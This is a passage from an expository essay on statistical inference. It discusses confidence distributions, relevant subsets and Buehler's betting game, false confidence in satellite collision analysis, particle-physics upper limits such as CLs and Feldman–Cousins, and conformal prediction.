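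c_f(θ; y) ∝ c₀(θ) × L(θ; y).

In the example, a first draw of 3 gives 2, 3 and 4 equal confidence and equal likelihood, so the implied prior is flat. A second draw of 5 rules out 2 and 3 and puts all the confidence on 4, while a second draw of 3 leaves each value with confidence 1/3. For the lamp, the implied prior is 1/ψ. An implied prior looks like a Bayesian's prior, but it is derived from the p-value rather than from anyone's opinion, and in some models it depends on the data.

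Their Theorem 1 concerns intervals that contain a fixed share γ of the full confidence density for every possible data set. No relevant subset exists for such intervals if four conditions hold:

- T is a single continuous quantity, and each of its quantiles rises strictly with θ;
- the implied prior is positive and has a finite total over any bounded closed range of θ;
- the logarithm of the implied prior is uniformly continuous in the data, so that nearby data sets give nearly the same prior;
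- the interval's endpoints stay bounded as long as the data do.

The theorem does not guarantee that γ equals the coverage probability, but the two are equal if T contains all the information in the data, as the mean of the test scores does. If T is sufficient only together with an ancillary statistic, γ equals the coverage among samples with the same value of that statistic. The draws in the example are discrete, so the first condition fails, but the figures still agree after conditioning on the difference between the draws. When two ancillaries conflict, as with the coloured tickets, the market has no single price, although Pawitan and colleagues maintain that the individual bettor is still protected.

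The theorem supports confidence as a degree of belief less strongly than the betting argument suggests. Its proof still works if the implied prior is replaced by any function that meets the same conditions, including an ordinary Bayesian prior, so a Bayesian with an eccentric opinion has no relevant subsets either. Only the market price distinguishes confidence from these alternatives. Pawitan and colleagues take the objective probability to be a coverage rate and assume that players who know the data and the model will settle on it. For Neyman, however, the objective probability that an interval contains the parameter is 0 or 1 once the data are observed. The argument still needs a step from a frequency to a single case, and assigning that step to the market instead of the statistician makes it no easier to justify.

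The players must also have no other relevant information. A player who knew that most real health effects are small would not pay 95 cents for a bet that the odds ratio in Gelman's example lies between 1.1 and 8.2.

### Is confidence a probability at all?

The journal version of the paper is Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2023), *Epistemic confidence in the observed confidence interval*. Pawitan and Youngjo Lee have also argued that confidence is an extended likelihood, not a probability. Extended likelihood is a kind of likelihood that also covers unobserved random outcomes. Once the data are in, the interval either contains θ or doesn't, but we can't observe which, and they assign an extended likelihood of 0.95 to the event that it does. *Comments on Confidence as Likelihood by Pawitan and Lee in Statistical Science* (2022) objects that they used the wrong extended likelihood, and that the right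 one does not support their reading.

Youngjo Lee, in a paper revised in June 2026, bases the confidence statement on the pivot alone. Saying that θ lies in the observed region means that the pivot's realised value is below some bound, and the confidence in this is the pivot's probability of falling below that bound. Confidence and coverage agree, even with several parameters, because both come from the same distribution. This avoids the paradoxes of treating θ as random, but it also makes the agreement a matter of definition, so it gives no new reason for belief to anyone who doubted that coverage should guide belief about one interval. Scott Lee, in separate work, reaches the same number by reading the level as a forecast of whether the interval covers θ.

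### Bickel's fair odds

David Bickel sets a weaker condition than Pawitan and colleagues. In *Coherent frequentism*, a 95 per cent interval supports 95 per cent certainty if, on the available information, 19 to 1 are approximately fair odds that it contains the parameter. This condition rules out absurd procedures, very conservative ones, and any that leave out substantial information, but it allows some relevant subsets. Bickel notes that such subsets are everywhere and treats the stated level as a practical approximation to the confidence that a fuller analysis would give.

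He compares this to driving a new car. If 99.5 per cent of speedometers in cars of that model are accurate to within one mile per hour, most drivers will trust their own when betting on whether they are within the speed limit. They would stop trusting it if it showed 10 miles per hour when the car was parked.

A complete set of nested confidence intervals gives a probability distribution for θ, which Bickel calls a frequentist posterior. It obeys the usual rules for rational decisions but does not come from a prior. When only approximate intervals are available, he allows a hypothesis to have a range of confidence levels. The lower end is the price at which someone would buy a bet on the hypothesis, and the upper end is the price at which they would sell one.

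Bickel, in *A frequentist framework of inductive reasoning*, gives a further argument for choosing this distribution over a Bayesian one. He compares rules for assigning probabilities to hypotheses by how badly they do in a betting game at the parameter value least favourable to them. Only confidence distributions make this worst case as good as possible. The laboratory's credible interval illustrates the danger, since its stated probability is 95 per cent whatever θ is, but it covers θ only 11 per cent of the time if θ is 4. The staff could reply that they have good reason to think θ is not 4 and see no point in guarding against that case. Bickel lets them use what they know by expressing it as a confidence distribution, for instance one based on imaginary data, and combining it with the distribution from the real data.

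### Several parameters

A posterior for several parameters gives a posterior for anything calculated from them. Confidence distributions lack this property, which was the main obstacle for Fisher.

Fisher's dispute with Bartlett was about such a case, which statisticians now call the Behrens–Fisher problem. Each of two normal means has a good fiducial distribution, Student's t centred at the sample mean. Fisher combined the two to get a distribution for the difference between the means, and Bartlett criticised the error rate of this method.

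Applying the ordinary rules of probability to a confidence distribution can fail even with one parameter. Suppose the confidence distribution for θ is normal, centred on the measurement x with standard deviation 1, and a researcher wants to know the size of θ regardless of its sign. Under those rules, the confidence that the size is at most 0.1 is the area under the distribution between −0.1 and 0.1. This is never more than 8 per cent, because the normal curve is never higher than 0.4 and the range is 0.2 wide. But if θ is 0.1, a proper confidence distribution for the size would give this claim a confidence that varies uniformly between 0 and 100 per cent across repeated measurements.

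The error grows with the number of parameters. Charles Stein's 1959 example has many unknown means, each measured once with a standard deviation of 1. The goal is to estimate the length of the vector of means, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose there are a hundred means whose squares add up to 100. The squares of the measurements will add up to about 200, because each error contributes 1 on average. Treating each mean as normally distributed around its measurement adds another 100. The resulting distribution for the squared length is centred near 300 with a standard deviation of about 32, so its 95 per cent interval will almost never contain the true value of 100.

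The remedy is to construct a confidence distribution for the true length directly from the distribution of the measured length. This restores the coverage, but each new question then needs its own calculation, and the answers need not be consistent with one another as answers from a single posterior are. Hjort and Schweder concede that theories of when the ordinary rules are safe are "far from complete".

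The direct construction has its own difficulty, because the same realised interval can come from procedures with different coverage probabilities, and anyone who wants to attach one of them to the interval must first choose a procedure. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (Lee and Lee, 2023) gives an example with two means. When the measured length is 2, the usual constructions give the interval from 0 to 3.45 as both a 95 per cent and a 90 per cent interval. When it is 1, procedures with 60, 90 and 95 per cent coverage all give the interval from 0 to 2.29. The confidence distribution assigns 95 per cent to both intervals, because it places a point mass on a length of exactly 0. Earlier writers thought this point mass paradoxical, but Lee and Lee show that coverage depends on it.

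### Satellites and false confidence

Stein's problem with two means arises in practice when engineers estimate how close two satellites will pass. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) examine the usual method, which spreads a normal distribution around the estimated positions and calculates the probability that the distance is less than R, the combined radius of the two objects. That distribution is both a flat-prior posterior and a fiducial distribution.

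Suppose the estimated miss distance is 5R, and let S be the standard deviation of the estimate in each direction. As S grows, the probability of a collision first rises, to about 1.5 per cent when S is 3.5R, and then falls, to about 0.1 per cent when S is 20R. Engineers call this probability dilution. Taken at face value, it means that worse tracking makes satellites safer. But only the estimate is uncertain here. The fall in probability would make sense if the satellites themselves were moving at random, since a random push would probably knock them off a collision course.

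Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the probability of a collision cannot exceed 1 − exp(−R²/2S²). Operators usually work with an S more than ten times R. Balch and colleagues describe a NASA group that treats a probability above 0.00044 as high risk.

| S divided by R | Highest possible collision probability | Lowest possible probability of a miss | Chance that the NASA threshold flags a real head-on collision |
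|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50% | 99.50% | 91% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 99.88% | 65% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0% |

Balch and colleagues call this false confidence and prove that it extends beyond satellites. If a method turns data into a probability distribution for θ with a bounded density, then for any true θ, and for any level of belief and any frequency below 100 per cent, there is a false claim to which the method assigns at least that much belief at least that often.

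The proof is short. Because the density has an upper bound, a narrow enough range around the true value of θ can hold only a small probability. The rest goes to the false claim that θ lies outside the range. If the true mean test score is 50, the confidence distribution gives at least 95 per cent probability to the claim that the mean is not between 49.875 and 50.125, whatever sample the researcher draws. More data would not help, because the same argument applies to a narrower range.

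Few people would ask about that claim, so the theorem matters only where the claims it affects are of interest. Balch and colleagues accept that one has to check this case by case, but they also conclude that the frequentists are right about such probabilities and the Bayesians wrong.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reply that a confidence distribution built directly for the distance avoids the problem, at least for claims that θ lies in some interval. This is because an interval that excludes the true value lies entirely on one side of it, so its confidence cannot exceed that of the whole side, which is above 95 per cent in only 5 per cent of samples.

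In the simulation, the true distance is 1.99, just below the collision threshold of 2. The Bayesian probability of a miss grows as the noise increases, but the confidence in a miss exceeds 95 per cent for only 5 per cent of data sets. For a measured distance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the confidence in a collision is 22 per cent, while the flat-prior posterior probability is just under 5 per cent.

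Ryan Martin and others have argued that the theorem applies to this confidence distribution too. Lee and Lee reply that Martin and the others overlooked the lump of confidence at a distance of 0, and that the distribution avoids false confidence for the claim of interest. They are right about a collision, but the distribution doesn't prevent false confidence in claims that extend on both sides of the truth, like the one about the test scores.

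### Beliefs that need not add up to one

Balch and colleagues attribute the problem to additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. When the data are poor, an operator should have little belief in a collision, but additivity then requires a strong belief in a miss.

Martin (2016), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, does not require beliefs to add up like probabilities. His inferential model is any procedure that turns the data and a statistical model into a degree of belief for every claim about θ. Bayesian posteriors and confidence distributions are examples, but the definition also includes procedures in which a claim and its denial can both receive little belief. Martin then requires validity. At the 95 per cent level, this means that any given false claim receives a belief of 0.95 or more in at most 5 per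 cent of samples.

For the test scores, a simple valid model gives a claim the confidence level of the largest ordinary confidence interval that fits inside it. A false claim gets 95 per cent or more at most 5 per cent of the time, because any interval inside it misses the true value. The claim that the mean is between 48.08 and 55.92 still gets 95 per cent, but the false claim that it is not between 49.875 and 50.125 gets only about 65 per cent, the level of the interval from 50.125 to 53.875.

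| Sample mean | Confidence in the false claim | Belief in the false claim | Belief in its denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 52 | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 54 | 99% | 95% | 0% |

With a sample mean of 52, about a third of the belief supports neither the claim nor its negation. This resembles Bickel's separate buying and selling prices. Someone with these beliefs would pay up to 65 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true, but would not sell that bet for less than a dollar.

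Requiring validity weakens conclusions even where the confidence distribution was already safe. With a sample mean of 52, the confidence that the true mean is above 50 is 84 per cent, but the belief is only 68 per cent, because it comes from an interval centred on 52, which can run only from 50 to 54 if it is to stay above 50.

Lee and Lee raise this objection in the satellite problem. When tracking is poor, no region with an appreciable confidence level fits inside the small collision zone, so the belief in a collision stays near zero even when one is coming. An operator who moved satellites only on positive evidence of a collision would then never move them. Balch and colleagues instead recommend moving whenever the uncertainty regions around the two satellites overlap. This caps the rate of undetected collisions at whatever level the operator chooses, but with uncertainties of hundreds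 of metres, the operator would also move satellites to avoid many objects that were never going to hit them.

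## Can someone who sees the data win bets against the stated level?

Pawitan and colleagues priced a realised interval by imagining a market of players. In 1959, Robert Buehler had used a game with two players to find out whether someone who looked at the data before betting could make money from a stated confidence level. Neyman offered no odds on a realised interval, so a profit would not count against his view. For Fisher and Cox, it would mean that the researcher had counted the wrong repetitions, and for a Bayesian, that the stated level was not a posterior probability. It would matter most to those who attach the confidence level to the realised interval, because 95 per cent confidence in an interval amounts to offering odds of 19 to 1 on it.

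### Buehler's game

Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, retells the game for particle physicists, calling the players Peter and Paula. Peter repeats an experiment and announces a 95 per cent interval for μ each time. Paula sees the same data and knows Peter's rule, but knows no more about μ than he does. After each announcement she can bet that the interval misses μ, bet that it contains μ, or decline to bet. A referee who knows μ settles the bets.

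Suppose the two stakes always add up to a dollar. To bet against an interval, Paula risks 5 cents to win 95. If the intervals she bets against contain μ with probability p, her average gain per bet, in dollars, is

0.95 × (1 − p) − 0.05 × p = 0.95 − p.

Suppose someone sees the data and bets against a 95% interval, risking 5 cents to win 95. If p is the conditional coverage given what she saw, her average gain is 0.95 − p dollars, the amount by which that coverage falls short of the stated level. If she bets on the interval instead, risking 95 cents to win 5, her average gain is p − 0.95 dollars.

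Paula's difficulty is that p usually depends on μ. Suppose Peter is estimating the mean test score of a region, with a standard error of 2, and Paula bets against his interval whenever the sample mean is above 60. If the true mean is 50, she very rarely gets to bet, but she wins every time she does. If it is 60, she breaks even. If it is 64, the intervals she bets against contain it 97 per cent of the time, so she loses 2 cents a bet on average. Casella reports a theorem of G. K. Robinson's that no strategy of betting on or against intervals of fixed width centred on the estimate gains at every μ, when the parameter only shifts the distribution of the data.

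Buehler defined the bias of a subset as its conditional coverage minus the stated level. Paula bets against the intervals when the bias is negative, because they contain μ too rarely, and on them when it is positive. A subset is semi-relevant if its bias has the same sign for every μ, so that Paula gains on average whatever μ is. It is relevant if the bias also stays at least some fixed distance from zero.

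A one-sided limit shows the difference between semi-relevant and relevant. Peter takes one reading x, with a normal error whose standard deviation is 1, and announces that μ is at most x + 1.64. He is wrong only when the reading is more than 1.64 too low, which happens 5 per cent of the time. Paula bets against him whenever x is below 0. As long as μ is below 1.64, all his mistakes occur in samples on which she bets, so the coverage among those samples is

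1 − 0.05 / P( x < 0 | μ ).

| True mean μ | Readings below 0 | Coverage among those readings | Paula's average gain per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 97.7% | 94.9% | 0.1 cents |
| −1 | 84.1% | 94.1% | 0.9 cents |
| 0 | 50.0% | 90.0% | 5 cents |
| 1 | 15.9% | 68.5% | 26.5 cents |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0% | 95 cents |

Paula gains in every row, but the gain shrinks towards zero as μ becomes more negative. If μ can be any number, the readings below 0 are therefore only a semi-relevant subset. If μ cannot be negative, the first two rows drop out, so she gains at least 5 cents a bet and the subset is relevant.

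### A mean that cannot be negative

Physicists meet this second case when they look for something that may not exist, such as a rare process or a neutrino mass. The true mean μ cannot be below 0, but measurement error can push a reading x below 0. For a long time the usual 95 per cent upper limit was x + 1.64, in units of the measurement's standard deviation. It has exactly 95 per cent coverage for every possible μ, and no other one-sided rule at that level gives tighter limits.

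A reading below −1.64 gives a negative upper limit for a quantity that cannot be negative, so the interval is empty. Paula wins every time if she bets only against these intervals. Cousins shows that she can also profit by betting against the intervals from less extreme readings. Among readings below 0, coverage is at most 90 per cent, so Peter is wrong at least twice as often as he claims. Among readings below 0.7, it is at most 93.4 per cent, so the true odds in his favour are at most about 14 to 1, but he pays out at 19 to 1. A reading of 0.5 gives an upper limit of 2.14, which looks sensible, yet it belongs to a subset in which the stated level is too high for every possible μ.

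Cousins also gives an explanation that does not involve betting. If x is −1, even the best-fitting value that the model allows, μ = 0, is one standard deviation from the reading. The old rule gives an upper limit of 0.64, which is 1.64 standard deviations from the reading. The rule therefore counts the whole distance as evidence against larger values of μ, although every allowed value is at least one standard deviation away. This wrongly combines the question of whether the model fits with the question of which of its values fit best.

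In a 2002 comment, the statistician Leon Gleser connected the physicists' problem to the literature on relevant subsets. Physicists had been uneasy about the old rule since at least the 1980s. The Particle Data Group, which publishes the field's standard reference work, had already dropped it and came to describe three other methods instead.

The first is Bayesian, with a flat prior over the values from 0 upwards. The second, CLs, comes from the LEP collider at CERN. It rejects a value of μ only if a reading as low as x is at most a twentieth as probable under that value as it would be with no signal, so an experiment that gets a low reading by luck cannot exclude much. For this problem the two methods give the same limits, which have more than 95 per cent coverage.

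Gary Feldman and Cousins proposed the third method, which has exactly 95 per cent coverage and never gives an empty interval. For each μ, it accepts the readings that are nearly as likely under μ as under the best-fitting allowed value. To avoid empty intervals, it has to accept every negative reading at μ = 0. To keep its coverage at 95 per cent, it must then reject μ = 0 for every reading above 1.64, so the interval for those readings has a lower endpoint greater than 0. Exact coverage without empty intervals therefore requires some two-sided intervals, which physicists who wanted a pure upper limit had to accept.

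| Reading x | Old upper limit | Upper limit, CLs or flat prior | Feldman–Cousins interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | none (empty) | 1.05 | 0 to 0.62 |
| −1 | 0.64 | 1.41 | 0 to 1.10 |
| 0 | 1.64 | 1.96 | 0 to 1.96 |
| 1 | 2.64 | 2.73 | 0 to 2.96 |
| 2 | 3.64 | 3.66 | 0.35 to 3.96 |

Paula's old strategy fails against Feldman–Cousins intervals. If μ is 0, every interval from a negative reading contains 0, so she loses every bet. Cousins had not found any semi-relevant subsets for this method but did not rule them out.

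In 2011 some physicists on ATLAS, one of the two large general-purpose experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, returned to the old upper limit but treated any reading below −1 as −1, so the limit could never fall below 0.64. This "power constraint" raises the coverage to 100 per cent for every μ up to 0.64. Formally it defeats Paula, since she loses all her bets against Peter if μ is in that range. But adding a single arbitrary value, say 3.14159, to every interval would defeat her in the same formal sense. Cousins was not reassured by the constraint, because for μ just above 0.64 the limits from readings below −1 are always wrong.

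Gleser had another objection to floors of this kind. If the size of the measurement error really is known, a more negative reading is stronger evidence that μ is small, so the limit should keep falling. Anyone who finds that limit too strict doubts the model, and should include that doubt in the model by treating the size of the error as uncertain.

ATLAS and its sister experiment CMS have since made CLs their usual method for upper limits, and many neutrino experiments use Feldman–Cousins intervals. Some dark matter searches still use power constraints.

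### Student's t interval

Fisher had denied that Student's t interval has any recognisable subsets. In 1963, Buehler and A. P. Feddersen published a counterexample for the 50 per cent interval from two measurements. They showed that its coverage is at least 51.8 per cent among samples whose mean is close to zero relative to their spread.

Brown (1967), in *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test*, extended the result to every confidence level and every sample size, and found that the effect was larger than they had thought. For two measurements and an interval with an error rate of α, he constructed a subset in which the error rate is never more than

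α / (2 − α).

When the midpoint of a 95 per cent interval is within about one interval width of zero, the interval misses the true value at most 2.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. If Paula bets on the interval in every such sample, she gains at least 2.4 cents a bet on average.

Since the overall coverage is exactly 95 per cent, the samples outside Brown's subset must have lower coverage, and Paula can bet against their intervals. If the true mean is 0, she wins all of these bets, because the intervals' midpoints are so far from 0 that the intervals exclude it. But if the true mean is many standard deviations from 0, nearly every sample is outside the subset, so the coverage there is almost 95 per cent. These samples are therefore only semi-relevant. Researchers who report an interval only after a significant test select samples in much the same way.

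Robinson (1976), in *Properties of Students t and of the Behrens-Fisher Solution*, proved that the t interval has no relevant subset with negative bias, so nobody can bet that its stated level is too high and be sure of more than an arbitrarily small gain. His proof uses the fact that the interval is a limit of Bayesian intervals. He also reported that Fisher's intervals for the difference between two means, which Bartlett had criticised, always cover the true difference more often than stated.

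Influenced by these results, Robinson and others had concluded by the late 1970s that banning every semi-relevant subset was too strict, because even the t interval would fail, and that banning relevant subsets with negative bias was about right. Brown doubted that his discovery would lead to a useful new procedure, and was unsure whether any reasonable alternative to the t test lacked the same feature.

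Positive bias can also do harm, as when a client pays for extra data because an interval looks too wide, though its real coverage is 97.4 per cent. But it does not lead the person relying on the interval to underestimate the risk of error.

### How a prior protects Peter

Buehler and David Wallace both noticed in 1959 that Bayesian intervals do well in this game, and Donald Pierce and Robinson later generalised the result. If Peter has a proper prior, one whose total probability is 1, and states the posterior probability of each interval, then Paula has no strategy that gains at every value of the parameter. In *Conditional Properties of Statistical Procedures* (1979), Robinson set out a systematic set of definitions and also let Paula vary the size of her bets.

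The proof takes only a few lines. Let b(x) be the size of Paula's bet when the data are x, from 1 for a full bet against the interval to −1 for a full bet on it. If the parameter is θ, her average gain is

G(θ) = the average over samples of b(X) × ( 0.95 − I ),

where I is 1 if the interval contains θ and 0 if it does not. Now average G(θ) over Peter's prior. This gives her average gain in a world where θ comes from the prior and the data then come from θ. We can work out the same average in the other order, fixing the data first and letting θ vary according to the posterior. For any given data, the average of I is then the posterior probability that the interval contains θ, which is 0.95. The bracket averages to zero, so her gain is zero for every possible data set and zero overall. If G(θ) were positive for every θ, its average would be positive as well, which is a contradiction.

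Müller and Norets (2016), in *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems*, give a version for a game in which Paula can only bet against intervals. In that game, Peter is safe if each of his intervals has a posterior probability of at least 95 per cent.

Peter is safe even if the prior is a poor one. The laboratory's 95 per cent credible interval has very low coverage if θ is 4. Suppose Paula bets against that interval whenever the measurement is above 3. She wins every bet if θ is 0 and 87 per cent of them if θ is 4, but she loses almost all of them if θ is 2. Because she doesn't know θ, she can't be sure of a profit. An interval can therefore pass the betting test and fail the coverage requirement, or the reverse.

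The proof fails for a flat prior over the whole number line because the total weight is infinite. For the limit x + 1.64, the posterior probability that μ is below the limit is then exactly 95 per cent for every x, so Paula's average gain is zero for any given x. Yet if she bets against the limit whenever x is below 0, her average gain is positive for any given μ. The two orders of averaging give different results, which can happen when infinitely many gains and losses have to cancel. Casella gives a weaker result that still holds for many priors with infinite total weight. Under some technical conditions, if every interval has a posterior probability of at least the stated level, there are no relevant subsets with negative bias. The flat-prior limits that physicists use meet this requirement by construction.

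### Which converse is open

The theorem shows that a proper prior is enough to protect Peter. Pierce (1973), in *On Some Difficulties in a Frequency Theory of Inference*, proved the converse, that he needs one, for parameters with finitely many possible values. In that case, any procedure that is not Bayesian gives Paula a winning strategy and has subsets in which the coverage differs from the stated level by at least a fixed amount.

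An example from Müller and Norets has two possible parameter values, A and B, and three possible observations.

| True value | Observation 1 | Observation 2 | Observation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| B | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |

One 95 per cent procedure reports A after observation 1, B after observation 2, and the empty set after observation 3. It is built from the most powerful tests, and no other 95 per cent procedure reports fewer values on average. But the empty set has probability zero under every prior, so Paula can wait for observation 3 and bet against it. If Peter reported both values after observation 3, he would be safe from her bets, and his coverage would rise to 97.5 per cent.

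The converse is not settled for parameters with infinitely many possible values. In that case, Pierce's result holds only for procedures that fail to be Bayesian in a particular weak sense. Casella expected a procedure to have no relevant subsets exactly when it is a limit of Bayesian procedures, but wrote that nobody had proved this. In 2011, Cousins still described the full connection as unknown, especially for priors with infinite total weight.

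Müller and Norets, by contrast, treat the question as answered, writing that a procedure is safe from Paula if and only if its intervals contain Bayesian credible sets for some prior. This claim is hard to accept as stated when the parameter can be any number. If "some prior" covers only proper priors, the ordinary interval x ± 1.96 seems to be a counterexample, since it is safe from Paula but, according to Casella, credible sets from proper priors cannot keep a frequentist guarantee. If the phrase also covers flat priors, x + 1.64 is a counterexample, because it is a flat-prior limit that Paula can beat.

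The answer is clear for a large class of models, those with a symmetry. For example, shifting all the data by 3 metres may shift the parameter by 3 metres. Bondar (1977), in *A Conditional Confidence Principle*, showed that in such models, if the group of symmetries satisfies a technical condition, the credible sets from the prior that matches the symmetry (the flat prior, for shifts) pass a version of Buehler's test. Hooper (1984), in *A Conditional Property of Invariant Confidence and Prediction Regions*, found that a procedure that respects the symmetry resists a strong form of betting if and only if its stated coverage is conditional on the features of the data that the symmetry leaves unchanged. For the lost submarine, that feature is the distance between the bubbles, so Hooper's theorem leads to the same conditioning that Fisher would recommend.

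### Finding out how much Paula can win

Relevant subsets can be hard to spot. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) looks for them in a method of combining measurements that may disagree. Neither the samples with the most disagreement nor those with the least have coverage below the stated level for every physically possible true value. An approximate calculation indicates that a subset combining both groups does have coverage below that level for every such value.

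Müller and Norets therefore use a computer to search for Paula's best strategy, and measure how unreasonable a procedure is by her average winnings. If the stated level is 95 per cent, she can win at most about 5 cents per experiment. They also offer her worse odds, to see how far the stated level would have to fall before her profit disappeared. With Cox's two instruments, her profit disappears after a fairly small drop. If a procedure sometimes gives an empty interval, her profit never disappears, because she can choose to bet only when the interval is empty.

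One of their results bears on Mayo's defence of intervals that cover the whole range of possible values, which she takes to mean that the data were uninformative. Suppose a procedure has exactly 95 per cent coverage and sometimes reports the whole range. Those reports are always correct, so the remaining ones must be correct less than 95 per cent of the time, and Paula can bet against them. This is true even if the whole-range reports are sensible.

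Economists often estimate the effect of a cause they cannot manipulate by using an instrument, a variable that influences the cause but has no other connection with the outcome. If the instrument barely influences the cause, ordinary intervals are unreliable, and many researchers use the Anderson–Rubin interval, which keeps exact coverage however weak the instrument is. In the simplest version, with an instrument that has no influence at all, this interval is the whole range of possible values about 85 per cent of the time. The other 15 per cent of intervals contain the true value only about 66 per cent of the time. Müller and Norets find that when the instrument is very weak, Paula can win close to the maximum. At odds of 9 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, her guaranteed profit is practically zero.

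Their remedy is to start from a credible set for a chosen prior and enlarge it just enough to give 95 per cent coverage at every parameter value. For the Anderson–Rubin problem, the enlarged set is the same as the old interval when the data are very weak or very strong, and up to about 20 per cent longer in between. The choice of prior affects the length, but both guarantees hold for any prior.

### Objections to the game

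The statistician Donald Fraser thought the betting game was unfair. In *Confidence, Posterior Probability, and the Buehler Example* (1977), he defended the view that in some models a confidence level is also an objective posterior probability. His opponents had cited Buehler's betting strategy against a model with two possible errors, as well as Buehler and Feddersen's example.

A strategy of this kind works as follows. The parameter θ is a whole number, and the reading x is equally likely to be one too high or one too low. Peter therefore has 50 per cent confidence that θ is x − 1. Paula bets at even odds that he is right, but her stake, in dollars, is

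1/2 + x / (2 + 2|x|),

halved, which stays below a dollar and rises with x. She wins when the reading is too high and loses when it is too low. For any given θ, the reading that is too high is the larger of the two, so she always wins a little more than she loses.

 Her average gain is 12.5 cents if θ is 0, but only about a four-hundredth of a cent if θ is 100.

Fraser criticized judging confidence levels by such strategies and proposed a "balanced" form of the game, in which both of Buehler's strategies face large losses. The original game is lopsided because Paula chooses her bets after seeing the data and can decline to bet, while Peter must accept either side of every bet at one fixed price. In Walley's theory, a person can instead quote a cautious price for each side. When the data provide little information, that person is unwilling to bet against a hypothesis or its denial, so Paula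 has nothing to exploit.

Fraser's complaint is strongest against strategies like the one with the rising stakes, whose guaranteed gain is vanishingly small, and against the t interval, whose only relevant subsets are ones where it covers the true value more often than stated. It is weak against the physicists' old limit, because no rebalancing can make an empty interval contain the true mean. Betting only makes the fault vivid. As Müller and Norets point out, one can state it without bets, as conditional coverage that is too low for every possible value of the parameter.

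Another defence is that Paula's long-run profit doesn't matter for a single bet. Peter has one interval in front of him, and it either contains μ or doesn't. Lee uses a thought experiment to argue that a person who has to bet on one interval should use the procedure's overall success rate, because the alternative, a probability of 0 or 1, doesn't help someone who can't tell which applies.

That is a good reason to prefer 95 per cent to "0 or 1", but Paula uses neither figure. She uses the success rate among samples like the one observed, which is a long-run rate just as the 95 per cent is. Peter has no reason to offer 19 to 1 unless long-run rates are relevant to a single bet, and if they are, he needs a reason to ignore the rate that takes account of what he can see. Neyman can avoid this problem by refusing to bet, but then the 95 per cent no longer expresses any degree of confidence in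 the interval from 48.08 to 55.92.

Peter cannot easily correct his stated level because, as Buehler saw, one sample can belong to several recognisable subsets whose biases differ in size and even in sign. A reading of −0.5, for example, is below 0, where coverage is at most 90 per cent, and also below 0.7, where coverage is at most 93.4 per cent. Both figures are only upper bounds, so neither gives Peter the right level. Paula can show that his level is wrong without being able to name a better one that holds for every μ.

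### Predicting the next case

The same problem arises when the unknown is a future observation, such as a patient's blood pressure next month. A researcher has records of past patients, each with features X and an outcome Y, and wants a range that will contain a new patient's outcome. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, produces such a range without assuming a particular distribution for the data.

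In the simplest version, the researcher fits a prediction rule to some of the records and then measures its errors on 99 others. The range for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest of those 99 errors. If the new patient comes from the same population, that patient's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors, so it has a 0.95 probability of being among the 95 smallest. This is true whether the prediction rule is good or bad.

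This 95 per cent is an average over patients. Suppose the prediction errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for the nine in ten patients who are stable and 3 for the one in ten who are unstable. With plenty of records, the method gives everyone a range of about 2.5 on either side of the prediction. That range contains the outcome for 99 per cent of stable patients but only 60 per cent of unstable ones. Paula would bet against the ranges for unstable patients and win an average of 35 cents a bet.

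Calibrating the two groups separately solves the problem if the researcher knows which patients are unstable and has enough of them. Ideally, the ranges would have 95 per cent coverage at every value of X, so that each patient's range was right for patients exactly like that one. Vovk proved in 2012 that no method can guarantee this for all distributions and still give informative ranges when X is continuous. Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani later examined how far one could relax the requirement.

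The reason is that a limited set of records contains nobody exactly like the new patient. Suppose we move the outcomes in any population far away, but only for people whose features are extremely close to the new patient's. If this group is small enough, the researcher's records will almost certainly include none of its members, so the method will give the same range as before. For the method to keep its guarantee, that range must also contain the new patient's outcome in the altered population. Since we could have moved that outcome anywhere, the range must usually be infinitely long.

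Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, 95 per cent coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve it is to require 99.5 per cent coverage overall. Even if all the failures fell in a single group containing a tenth of the population, that group's failure rate would be 0.5 per cent divided by 10 per cent, or 5 per cent. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do much better than this.

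Procedures that survive Paula's bets at every sample, such as the interval for the test scores, do so because they rely on a model. Assuming a normal distribution with a constant spread lets the researcher use every pupil's score to judge the error in any one sample. Without such an assumption, a researcher who wants a guarantee for the unstable patients has to name that group in advance and collect enough of its records for calibration.

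## Does a known success rate tell you how sure to be in one case?

Both players in Buehler's game assumed that they could use a long-run rate to decide how much to bet on a single interval. Neyman did not accept this. Whether a known rate should determine how sure someone is about one case is a philosophical question that also arises for much simpler things than intervals.

Someone tosses a fair coin and covers it before anybody sees how it landed. The result is already fixed as heads or tails, just as a realised interval either contains the true value or does not. Yet most people will still say that heads has a probability of one half, and would bet on it at even odds as readily as before the toss. Under Neyman's theory, the probability of heads is now either 0 or 1, because the result is fixed, like the thousandth decimal of π. But people who say "one half" are not mistaken about the coin,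 because they are describing how sure they are, and they have learned nothing about which side is up.

### From a rate to a degree of belief

Philosophers call reasoning from a known success rate to a single case direct inference. If 95 per cent of the batteries in a crate work and someone picks one at random, direct inference gives a 95 per cent degree of belief that it works. The philosopher Henry Kyburg built a theory of probability on it, in which every probability rests on a known frequency in some class that the case belongs to. Ian Hacking's version, the frequency principle, applies only if the frequency is all that one knows about the case. In 1965 Hacking used it to reconstruct Fisher's fiducial argument, but he also needed a principle about which data are irrelevant.

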